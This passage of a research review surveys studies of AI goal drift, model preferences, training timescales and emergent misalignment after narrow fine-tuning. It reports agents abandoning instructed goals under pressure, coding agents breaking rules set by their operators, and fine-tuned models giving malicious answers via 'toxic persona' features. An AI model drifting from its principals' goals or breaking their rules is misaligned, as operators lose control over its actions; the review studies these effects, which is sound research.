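Goal drift, the counterpart of persona drift, is an agent's departure from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund, with one quarter of trading per step. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. In one setting, the agent also received emails and news articles in favour of the other goal, but no instruction to switch goals. The drift score is how far the share of the budget invested in line with the agent's goal falls below the share in a run without pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

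Over 30 steps, the scores were 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Adding a few sentences to the prompt that called the assigned objective the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

In a harder setting, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, even when the temporary phase lasted 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

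Arike and colleagues tested whether distance alone weakens an agent's goal, as it would if the goal were a trace that faded with a fixed relaxation time. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, nearly all the drift scores were much lower. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with a meaningless sentence, and drift rose with the number of these replies. They concluded that agents drift mainly by copying the pattern of their earlier responses, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant. An agent that copies a meaningless sentence cannot trade, so its high drift score reflects imitation and does not show that it has adopted another goal.

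In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with later models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had these models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the goal in the prompt. The later models received only the transcript and the portfolio, so the continued drift did not depend on anything inside GPT-4o mini. In a second simulation, where the agent decided the order of the queue in an emergency room, most models recovered fully after such a handover.

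The portfolio can also make drift look more persistent than it is. In some runs where the goal changed, agents put all their new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. Suppose an agent invests the same sum every quarter, first in low-emission stocks for 32 quarters and then in profitable ones for 10. If it sells nothing and prices stay constant, 76% of the portfolio is still in low-emission stocks. Menon and colleagues' drift score counts the whole portfolio, which is the slow variable here, so the score would be 0.76 even though the last ten purchases all followed the current goal.

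### Errors across repeated attempts

A wrong objective stored in the weights should push every attempt at a task in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this by splitting errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the average attempt, and variance is the spread of the attempts around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose two coding agents each fail 10% of a project's tests. The first fails the same tests every time, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second fails each test in a random 10% of runs. Its total error is 0.1, made up of a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.

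The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, and the first three also on software tasks, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning and on tasks that took more actions. Since harder questions tend to take longer, they also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests a different explanation, that a long argument can make more of the answers to a question seem plausible than a short one. If so, the result may be due more to the questions than to the models.

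Larger models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no better or slightly worse. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

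These results are evidence against a single wrong objective as the main source of error on long tasks, but they don't rule out an objective that lasts for one run. Suppose an agent picks one of two wrong goals at random when it starts, then pursues it for 200 actions. Its behaviour would vary a lot between runs, even though its goal was stable within each run. The researchers agreed, in response to the critical post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, that they had measured only consistency across attempts, and that whether errors within one transcript are related is a separate question.

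### Preferences across repeated choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. Examples include "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

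P(x over y) = F((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

The largest models were very consistent. Their preferences formed a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems that guide their actions.

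*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) trained an open model to have a known attitude to risk, then accurately recovered that attitude from choices the model had not seen in training. Weights can therefore store a utility function. But the paper also found that economically irrelevant features affected models' choices.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate a model to work harder. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

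| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The utilities predicted what the models chose but had no detectable effect on how well they worked. A harmful outcome did make their work worse, so the models were not ignoring the outcomes. An objective could also affect behaviour other than quality of work. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted what models advised about donations and which requests they refused.

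Another difficulty is that an agent's behaviour can change over repeated decisions even when its utility is fixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates the utility of an outcome from the value of an action, which also depends on the rounds remaining and on what the other player may do. In a ten-round game, an agent that cares only about its own payoff might cooperate for nine rounds and betray its partner in the last, without any change of objective.

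### A stored objective or a goal reread at every step

Mazeika and colleagues' rankings and Song and Zhu's potentials are evidence that weights store something like an objective. But both come from models that started fresh for each choice, so they describe frozen parameters. The goal in an agent's instructions can change while the weights stay the same. The agent could carry that goal forward or reread it at every step.

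Menon and colleagues changed an agent's goal partway through a run. The agent first maximised profit for 15 steps. They then edited the original system prompt to call for minimum emissions, and the same model continued for 10 more steps with its earlier actions still in the transcript. GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately, as we would expect if the goal were a driven variable. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, though Sonnet usually succeeded when it could reason before acting.

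The failures could come from the model rereading the 15 steps of profit-seeking still in the transcript, so they aren't clear evidence of a stored goal. Sonnet also doesn't seem to have a fixed preference for profit, since the standard version usually followed the user when the system prompt asked for profit and the user asked for low emissions. The simplest explanation is that all these models take their goal from the context, but some give more weight to the current instructions and others to their own past actions.

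Training still seems to affect which instructions an agent will abandon. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. Comments in the code gave reasons to break the rule. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of its ten runs at the start and in all ten by the ninth task. With the two reversed, it showed little drift. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry on two of the three pairs of values, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

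A preference for security stored in the weights would explain this asymmetry, although the arguments for security may also have been more persuasive. The weights did not change between tasks, so such a preference would not by itself explain why the violations increased from task to task. That increase looks more like the effect of a slow variable, but the agent also saw more comments as it went on, and these stayed in its context. Saebo and colleagues did not remove the old comments to see whether the violations would stop.

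## Fast and slow change during training

If a coding agent's weights store a preference for security, training put it there. During training, the weights are the system that changes, and we measure time in training steps. We can then ask which quantities in the weights change slowly, and whether anything else changes in response to them.

### Why gradient descent has many timescales

Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, moves the weights w a little at each step in the direction that reduces the loss L (the measure of the model's error) fastest:

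new w = w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the step size. Near a minimum, the loss curves upwards more steeply in some directions than in others. In a direction with curvature c, it rises as ½cx², where x is the distance still to go, and each step multiplies x by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1:

| Curvature c | Factor per step | Relaxation time (steps) | Share of x left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.003% |
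| 0.001 | 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99% |

A single step size therefore produces relaxation times that differ by a factor of about 1,000. A real network has millions of directions with widely varying curvatures, so we should expect many different relaxation times, not necessarily with a gap between the short and long ones.

The second direction is slow because the loss hardly depends on it. At x = 1, the second direction adds 0.0005 to the loss, while the first adds 0.5. This is almost the opposite of what we want from a slow variable, which should strongly affect everything else. A slow direction could still matter for inputs that are rare in the training data, but its slowness is not evidence that it does.

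### Training at the edge of stability

If the curvature exceeds 2/η, the factor 1 − ηc is below −1, so x changes sign and grows at every step. By 2021 researchers had found that training usually doesn't break down at that point, despite this instability. The sharpness S, which is the largest curvature in any direction, tends to rise to 2/η and then stay close to it, a regime known as the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small image classifier trained with a step size of 0.01. Its sharpness reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900 and stayed near it.

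An automatic correction keeps training stable. When the weights oscillate by an amount x along the sharpest direction, the gradient gains an extra term, ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. Gradient descent steps against this term, which lowers the sharpness. Larger oscillations lower it more, until it falls below the limit and the oscillations die down.

Cohen and colleagues averaged over these oscillations to get an equation for the smoothed path of the weights, which they call the central flow. With one oscillating direction it is

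dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average of x². Only one value of σ² holds the sharpness exactly at its limit, and it depends only on the current smoothed weights. The slow path therefore determines how large the fast oscillations are on average, which is close to the weaker, statistical form of the slaving principle. In return, the oscillations affect the path only through their variance. In experiments on several kinds of network, the central flow stayed close to the real weights over long periods, whereas an equation without the extra term drifted away. The loss along the central flow also falls steadily, even when the measured loss goes up and down.

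This derivation was informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) derives the central flow from a more explicit picture, in which the weights move along the gently sloping floor of a steep valley. If ε is the steepness of the floor relative to the walls, the weights bounce between the walls from one step to the next, the sharpness overshoots and recovers over about 1/√ε steps, and the weights move along the floor over about 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, the last two take about 100 and 10,000 steps. Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong support, because the method does not prove convergence, and notes that the prediction fails in some artificial examples.

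Other recent models keep the middle timescale. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the overshoot in sharpness that the central flow averages away, and *Rod Flow* (2026), by Eric Regis and Sinho Chewi, also follows faster changes. The central flow is the coarsest of these descriptions, which makes it the most useful for finding slow variables. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) restates it as a rule that the weights follow the ordinary gradient but must stay in the region where training is stable. The central flow's main limitation is that it assumes every step uses the whole dataset. Language models learn from small random batches, and Cohen and colleagues leave that case open.

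The valley picture also helps with an older dispute about whether learning happens in the few steepest directions. A large gradient need not produce lasting movement, so learning may happen elsewhere even though Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer reported in 2018 that the gradient soon lies mostly within those directions. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1 and the weights oscillate between 0.1 and −0.1 in a direction with curvature 20, where the gradient has size 2. In another direction the gradient is a constant 0.01. The steep direction accounts for over 99.99% of the gradient's squared length, but after 1,000 steps the weights have moved a distance of 1 in the gentle direction and made no net progress in the steep one.

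In *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* (2025), Song, Ahn and Yun confined the updates to the steepest directions, and the loss stopped falling. When they instead removed those directions from the updates, training worked about as well as before. This is consistent with Berthier's analysis, in which lasting progress happens along the valley floor. The steep directions still matter because oscillations along them steer the weights away from sharper regions.

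### A slow variable that undoes learning

Layers can also change on different timescales. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer as it learns a target that depends on a single direction in the input. The paper tracks the alignment R between the hidden units' weights and that direction (0 for none, 1 for perfect) and the size a of the output weights. In a very wide network, the current values of R and a are enough to predict their later values.

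A simple case shows what can go wrong. Let the target and the network each have a linear and a quadratic part of equal strength, with the two quadratic parts opposite in sign. The equations of Imai and colleagues then become

dR/dτ = ½a(1 − R²)(2 − 8R − 2aR − 8aR³)

da/dτ = R − 2R² − aR² − 2aR⁴

One unit of the time τ equals the network's width divided by the learning rate, in training steps. If R starts at 0 and a starts at 4, R rises almost at once to 0.12 while a barely changes. From then on, R recovers from small disturbances with a relaxation time of about 0.03, whereas a takes about 200 time units to double. In a network with 500 hidden units and a learning rate of 1, these times are about 15 and 100,000 training steps.

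R now follows a, as the slaving principle predicts. R shrinks as a grows, and by the time a has doubled, R has fallen to 0.08. As a grows without limit, R approaches zero and the network loses the feature it had learned. Imai and colleagues call this feature unlearning. In this case R falls as τ^(−1/3), so each halving takes eight times as long as the last, and the decline has no fixed relaxation time.

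The loss keeps falling even as the network stops fitting the quadratic part of the target, so it can't be used to detect that failure. Leaving out noise in the data, the loss is 1.50 at the start, 1.25 after the fast rise in R and 1.17 when a has doubled, and it approaches 1.00. It keeps falling because the product aR approaches 1, the value that fits the linear part of the target perfectly.

For other targets, the outcome can depend on the initial size of the output weights. Large initial weights favour unlearning, while smaller ones can let the alignment keep improving. Simulations of real networks with 500 and 1,000 hidden units showed the same general pattern over 10,000 steps, with some noise. Imai and colleagues based the separation of timescales mainly on simulations and proved it only for small R. They also note that a 2024 analysis assumed the reverse, with output weights changing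 faster than hidden ones. The output weights are a good example of a slow variable in this setting, but they may not be slow in every network.

### Order parameters for sudden learning

Some networks memorise their training examples quickly and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. The training set contained a fifth of all possible pairs. Over ten runs, the network memorised these within about 500 steps but took 14,360 steps on average to reach 99% accuracy on the rest.

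Their proposed order parameter is the spectral entropy of the activations just before the output:

H = −(Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln d

where pₖ is the share of the variance along the k-th principal component and d is the number of dimensions, here 128. H is 1 if the variance is spread evenly and 0 if it all lies in one direction. It fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time the network generalised, equivalent to going from 44 equally used directions to 19. In all ten runs a sharp drop in H came first, by 1,020 steps on average. Truong and colleagues also describe 0.61 as a critical threshold, but they define it as the average value of H at generalisation. It is therefore partly true by definition that networks reach the threshold at about that time.

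They also intervened during training by blending each example's activations with 10% of another example's. This delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps. When they kept the overall size of the weights the same as in normal training, the delay was about 8,300 steps, and 28 of 30 runs generalised. They conclude that the fall in entropy, rather than growth in the weights, mainly drives generalisation.

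Blending two unrelated examples multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This leaves the shares pₖ, and therefore H, unchanged, so any effect on H must come from what the network learns afterwards. Mixing in information about a different sum also makes the task harder, which alone could slow learning. All ten networks in the first experiment still generalised. Truong and colleagues accept that side effects could explain part of the delay.

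Low entropy is not enough for generalisation, because what the remaining directions represent also matters. In a network without attention, H fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but the network still failed on new examples after 80,000 steps. The transformer's remaining directions increasingly matched the regular waves that are useful for modular arithmetic, but this network's did not.

The most useful result is a forecast. Truong and colleagues fitted the formula

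remaining steps = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

so a network with H = 0.70 should generalise in about 4,700 steps. The formula explained 54% of the variation in the remaining time, and forecasts for a single run had a margin of about 6,000 steps either way. In a separate comparison of predictors, the size of the weights explained only 7%. The reported average error of 3% to 4% is much less informative, because it refers to forecasts made just before generalisation, when almost no time is left to predict. Truong and colleagues also relate the formula to critical slowing down, but it implies that H falls faster as the change approaches, and they did not measure recovery from a disturbance.

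Another candidate comes from the eigenvalues of the weights. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a random weight matrix W. The eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, WWᵀ, form a continuous band. Training adds a pattern to the weights, and when the pattern is strong enough, one eigenvalue separates from the band and its eigenvector begins to line up with the pattern.

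They solved a linear model in which the network has to learn a single pattern. Let q = (1 − ε)ᵗ be the fraction of the initial random weights left after t steps with step size ε. For a square matrix whose initial randomness has size σ, the eigenvalue separates when

1 − q > σq

This happens at step 69 with σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, and at step 239 with σ = 10. Yet the distance to the target shrinks by the same 1% per step in every direction. The spectrum can therefore change suddenly without any separation of timescales, so a sudden change in training is not evidence of a slow variable. Park and colleagues also report that aligned directions emerge in deep networks trained on real data.

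Researchers have also used the local learning coefficient to divide training into developmental stages. This number, λ, measures how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as we demand a lower loss. If V(δ) is the volume in which the loss is within δ of its minimum, then for small δ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

V(δ) ∝ δ^λ

For a single weight x, the coefficient λ is 1/2 if the loss is x² and 1/4 if it is x⁴, which has a flatter minimum. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues used plateaus in λ to mark stages in the training of small transformers. Their language model first learned pairs of words, then longer phrases, and later the attention patterns that let it continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. The coefficient helps date these changes, but we can't tell from a plateau alone whether it governs what the model learns next or only summarises what the model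 has already learned.

### Relaxation spectra in Pythia checkpoints

Each Pythia language model comes with 154 saved checkpoints from its training, so researchers can track a quantity from random weights to the finished model. In *Infrared Organization and Critical Cognitive Field Formation in Transformer Dynamics*, Chae (2026) tracked relaxation rates this way in Pythia-410M. For the main measurements, Chae used the first eight tokens of a prompt and calculated how small changes in the activations at layer 10 affect those at layer 11. This gives a matrix with 8,192 eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of magnitude m corresponds to a relaxation rate of −ln m, so disturbances shrink if m is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

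The number of shrinking patterns rose from about 3,900 in the untrained model to 6,700 at the end of training, while the number of growing patterns fell from 4,300 to 1,500. A sum that gives most weight to the slowest patterns peaked within about the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps, then declined to a steady level. At every checkpoint Chae examined, the slow patterns had a broad range of rates with no gap, so the spectrum would fail the separation test.

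These rates use one layer as the unit of time, as in Kayal and Dashti's study, so they don't measure how quickly the weights change. Training steps only label the successive checkpoints.

The slow patterns were also present before any training. A likely reason, which needs no new theory, is that each layer adds its result to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so most disturbances pass through nearly unchanged. Their eigenvalues have magnitudes close to 1, some slightly above and some slightly below. Near a rate of zero, any smooth distribution of such eigenvalues looks almost flat, which is roughly the shape Chae found.

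Chae instead interprets the measurements through "Cognitive Field Theory", in which the early peak marks a nearly critical stage in the formation of a collective "cognitive field". The data do not establish this. The evidence about behaviour is a set of sample continuations of one prompt, which Chae offers only as illustrations. Chae is more careful in a later paper, *Infrared Relaxation Modes and the Emergence of Collective Order in Neural Dynamics* (2026), stating that calculations from layer to layer give physical relaxation rates only if researchers first validate a law for how the system evolves. A nearly flat spectrum on its own shows neither long memory nor collective order. In the same paper, Chae fits an exponent of 0.627 ± 0.510 to the early peak and calls it consistent with the theoretical value of 1, but such a wide margin would fit many other theories.

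### From slow training to behaviour in use

A quantity that changes slowly in training need not govern a model's behaviour in use. For example, many networks have hidden units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. If we double all the weights into such a unit, including any constant term, and halve those going out, the network gives the same output for every input. The ratio between the two sets of weights could drift in this way for 100,000 steps without changing any output. Conversely, a network might learn something in its first hundred steps that affects all its later behaviour.

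Even a slow quantity that affects behaviour becomes a fixed parameter when training ends. After that, it could at most determine which slow variables the model has when it runs, as the weights of the sentiment networks determine their line attractors.

To connect the two, researchers would need to show that a quantity measured at one checkpoint predicts behaviour at later ones. The forecast by Truong and colleagues is the closest example here, but it predicts accuracy at arithmetic. For a disposition, researchers could measure a persona direction partway through training and use it to predict how the finished model behaves in long conversations. The prediction would have to work on new training runs and be more accurate than one based on the loss, the training step and the model's current behaviour. Otherwise the quantity might only reflect how far training has progressed.

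Researchers could then test whether the quantity controls later learning by changing it at a checkpoint, keeping the loss about the same, and resuming training on the same data. If it does, the altered model should learn to behave differently from an unaltered copy. If closure holds, two models that reach the same value by different routes should develop similarly when trained on the same data from then on. Repeating full training runs is expensive for large language models, but fine-tuning runs are short enough to repeat many times, including those in which harmful behaviour appears suddenly.

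## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

If a disposition is one variable that controls many behaviours, training that changes it should change all of them, including those absent from the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues came across an apparent case of this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw (described in Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

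### Insecure code and its control

The main control is a matching dataset in which the code is secure. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used both of the original datasets to train four models. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions from the original study, 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
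|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code did not harm the two GPT models, so the security flaws must have caused their decline. The secure-code control is less conclusive for the Qwen models. Qwen3's coherence score also fell, from 98.8 to 45.6 after secure code and to 51.2 after insecure code, so some of its apparent misalignment may be general damage from fine-tuning.

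Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, got the same effect without code, from bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. They also got it from reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and gives the model no harmful text to imitate, so they suggest that training draws on something the model already represents. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

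In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four smaller open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with at most one in 240 after training on good advice.

Such percentages are best compared within a single study. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially shifts the rate for the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, such as response length.

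### Directions that raise or lower misalignment

Several groups have looked for the shared variable in the activations. Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the misaligned and aligned answers of one fine-tuned model:

v = average activation over misaligned answers − average over aligned answers

Adding v to the activations of an ordinary model made it misaligned. To remove v, we scale it to length 1 and subtract the part of each activation vector h that points along it:

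h ← h − (h·v)v

Removing v made many differently trained models more aligned. Directions calculated from models trained on different harmful data were also very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for two random ones in a space this large.) However, the directions could be similar because they all represent harmful text, which differs in content from harmless text whatever produced it.

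Runjin Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating their persona vectors, the forerunners of the Assistant Axis, without harmful fine-tuning. They ran the same model under an "evil" and a "kind" system prompt and subtracted one average activation from the other. Narrow fine-tuning then shifted models along these vectors.

Wang and colleagues looked for features that control misalignment without choosing a trait in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and compared each feature's average activity before and after harmful fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered the model along each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The most effective, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering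 GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The rise in this feature's activity was enough to separate every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

The feature's activity also rose substantially when 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. We would expect roughly this pattern from a variable that governs behaviour, with the variable rising gradually and behaviour changing only past a threshold.

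Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in their four open models. One feature of Gemma 3 27B is active on attempts to coax a chatbot into an "evil" mode. Steering along this single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, more than fine-tuning on any of their harmful datasets did. Random features from the same pool almost never had such an effect. But they chose the candidates partly by their descriptions, and steering a model towards villainous speech would be expected to produce villainous answers. Suppressing a feature in the fine-tuned model is a better test of whether fine-tuning works through it.

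The results of that test were mixed. In Gemma 2, suppressing one feature cut misalignment to about 1% for all three kinds of bad advice. But the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to remove it across all three kinds. The amount a feature moved during fine-tuning also didn't predict how strongly steering along it would affect behaviour. If the three kinds of misalignment shared one variable, the feature that moved most should also be the best at inducing and removing misalignment.

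Other results also point to several variables. Wang and colleagues found that each harmful dataset produced its own mixture of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of the mixtures. Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that the feature whose activation fell most is strongly active at the start of every assistant reply. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. However, suppressing many of the features that best repaired misaligned models did little to corrupt the original model. OpenAI concludes that the toxic features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it.

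The personas involved seem to be present before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) calculated persona vectors from early checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that they still steered the finished assistant. Narrow fine-tuning may therefore strengthen a persona the model already had, because this is an easy way to make the bad answers more probable.

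None of this shows that the variable is slow during a conversation, because OpenAI and Vetter et al. both steered at every token, as in the capping experiments. Many of OpenAI's ten features encode properties shared across long stretches of a document, which is encouraging, but like topic features, they may simply be following the text.

### Similarity to the training data

A shared variable may not be necessary. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that harmful behaviour spreads to prompts that the original model already represents in a similar way to the training data. Their measure is

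distance = 1 − cosine similarity between h and m

where h is the original model's activation at the end of a test prompt and m is the average over the training prompts. They calculated both before any harmful training. Afterwards, another language model scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 822 real user prompts for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For the original models the correlation was only −0.07.

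This figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and correlated the averages, using the layer that gave the best result. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If distance explained only 5% of that variation (a correlation of 0.22 across individual prompts), averaging in groups of 20 would still give a correlation of about 0.72. The trend is real, but other causes could explain much of the difference between prompts.

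*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support. They used activations from before fine-tuning to predict alignment scores afterwards, with an R² of 0.22 to 0.52. They also report in their slides that the more the activations for test prompts overlapped with those for training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted the two, as a similarity account predicts.

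The format of the data matters too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as requests to complete a function, keeping the harmful content the same. On average, such format changes roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated their harmful features and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. This suggests that activating a villain feature during training is not enough to cause emergent misalignment.

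Li and colleagues also put the shared direction to a harder test by comparing datasets in different formats. In one model, Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. They then removed directions from the version trained on bad medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
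|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Its own | 1.3% |
| The one from the insecure-code version | 15.3% |

The last intervention more than tripled the problem, when it should have reduced it if both datasets had moved the model along the same line. Soligo's directions may therefore be similar because their training sets all consisted of advice.

Li and colleagues go further and reject the idea that these models adopt a general evil persona. When they told four original models to be evil, harmfulness had almost no relation to distance on average (−0.08), whereas insecure-code training gave −0.75 on the same prompts. But the models varied widely. For Olmo, the evil prompt gave −0.66, almost the same as fine-tuning (−0.65), while for Gemma it gave +0.69. An evil prompt evidently doesn't provide a single baseline for comparison, and for Olmo the two kinds of misalignment look alike.

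Distance also fails to predict the effect of small changes in wording. The researchers added one or a few random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, trying 200 such endings, and averaged 30 answers to each version. The highest and lowest averages for a question differed by 52 to 74 points out of 100, and distance did not predict which endings made the answers worse. A disposition that a stray token could switch on or off would fail the recovery test. But much of the spread could be chance. If a model gave a completely harmful answer 30% of the time, whatever the ending, the highest and lowest of 200 such averages would still typically differ by about 46 points. The endings do have some effect, because a direction fitted to the harm scores on other prompts predicted part of the variation, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

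### Damage to the model's personas

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning causes persona-model collapse, which is damage to the mechanisms a model uses to represent characters and tell them apart. They accept that this collapse can occur alongside a shift to a darker persona, so their proposal partly adds to the persona account.

They looked for collapse by asking each model to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. Each character rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. Answers moved to the ends of the scale after training on insecure code. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

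Characters also became less consistent. The measure of consistency is

R = 1 / average standard deviation of repeated answers

and it fell by 75% on average after insecure code, which means that repeated answers varied about four times as much. But it fell by 60% after secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning in general. The kind of variation differed more clearly. After secure code, answers that varied usually did so by a single point, while after insecure code they often varied by two or more.

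None of the models showed a detectable loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o still looked up numbers in a table without mistakes, so the models had not simply become worse at everything. Their moral ratings also differed from those the original models gave when playing toxic characters. The toxic characters rated care and fairness low, whereas most insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated almost every moral value highly.

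The evidence from activations is thinner. Costa and Vicente recorded Qwen3's activations for 1,000 personas and counted how many directions their differences effectively used:

PR = (sum of the variances)² / sum of the squared variances

Three directions with equal variance give a PR of 3, and variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a PR of 2. Moving all the personas equally towards evil would leave PR unchanged, so a fall in PR would be evidence of some other change. At the last layer, PR was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than in the original model, about 7 percentage points more than the change after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned models differed by only half a percentage point. Each came from one training run, and repeating the training might change PR by as much.

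"Collapse" also fits one of the findings awkwardly. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the average answers of different characters were 70% further apart on the study's measure. Costa and Vicente plausibly attribute this to the use of extreme ratings, but a model that could no longer distinguish its characters should give more similar answers for all of them.

### Fine-tuning meant to improve character

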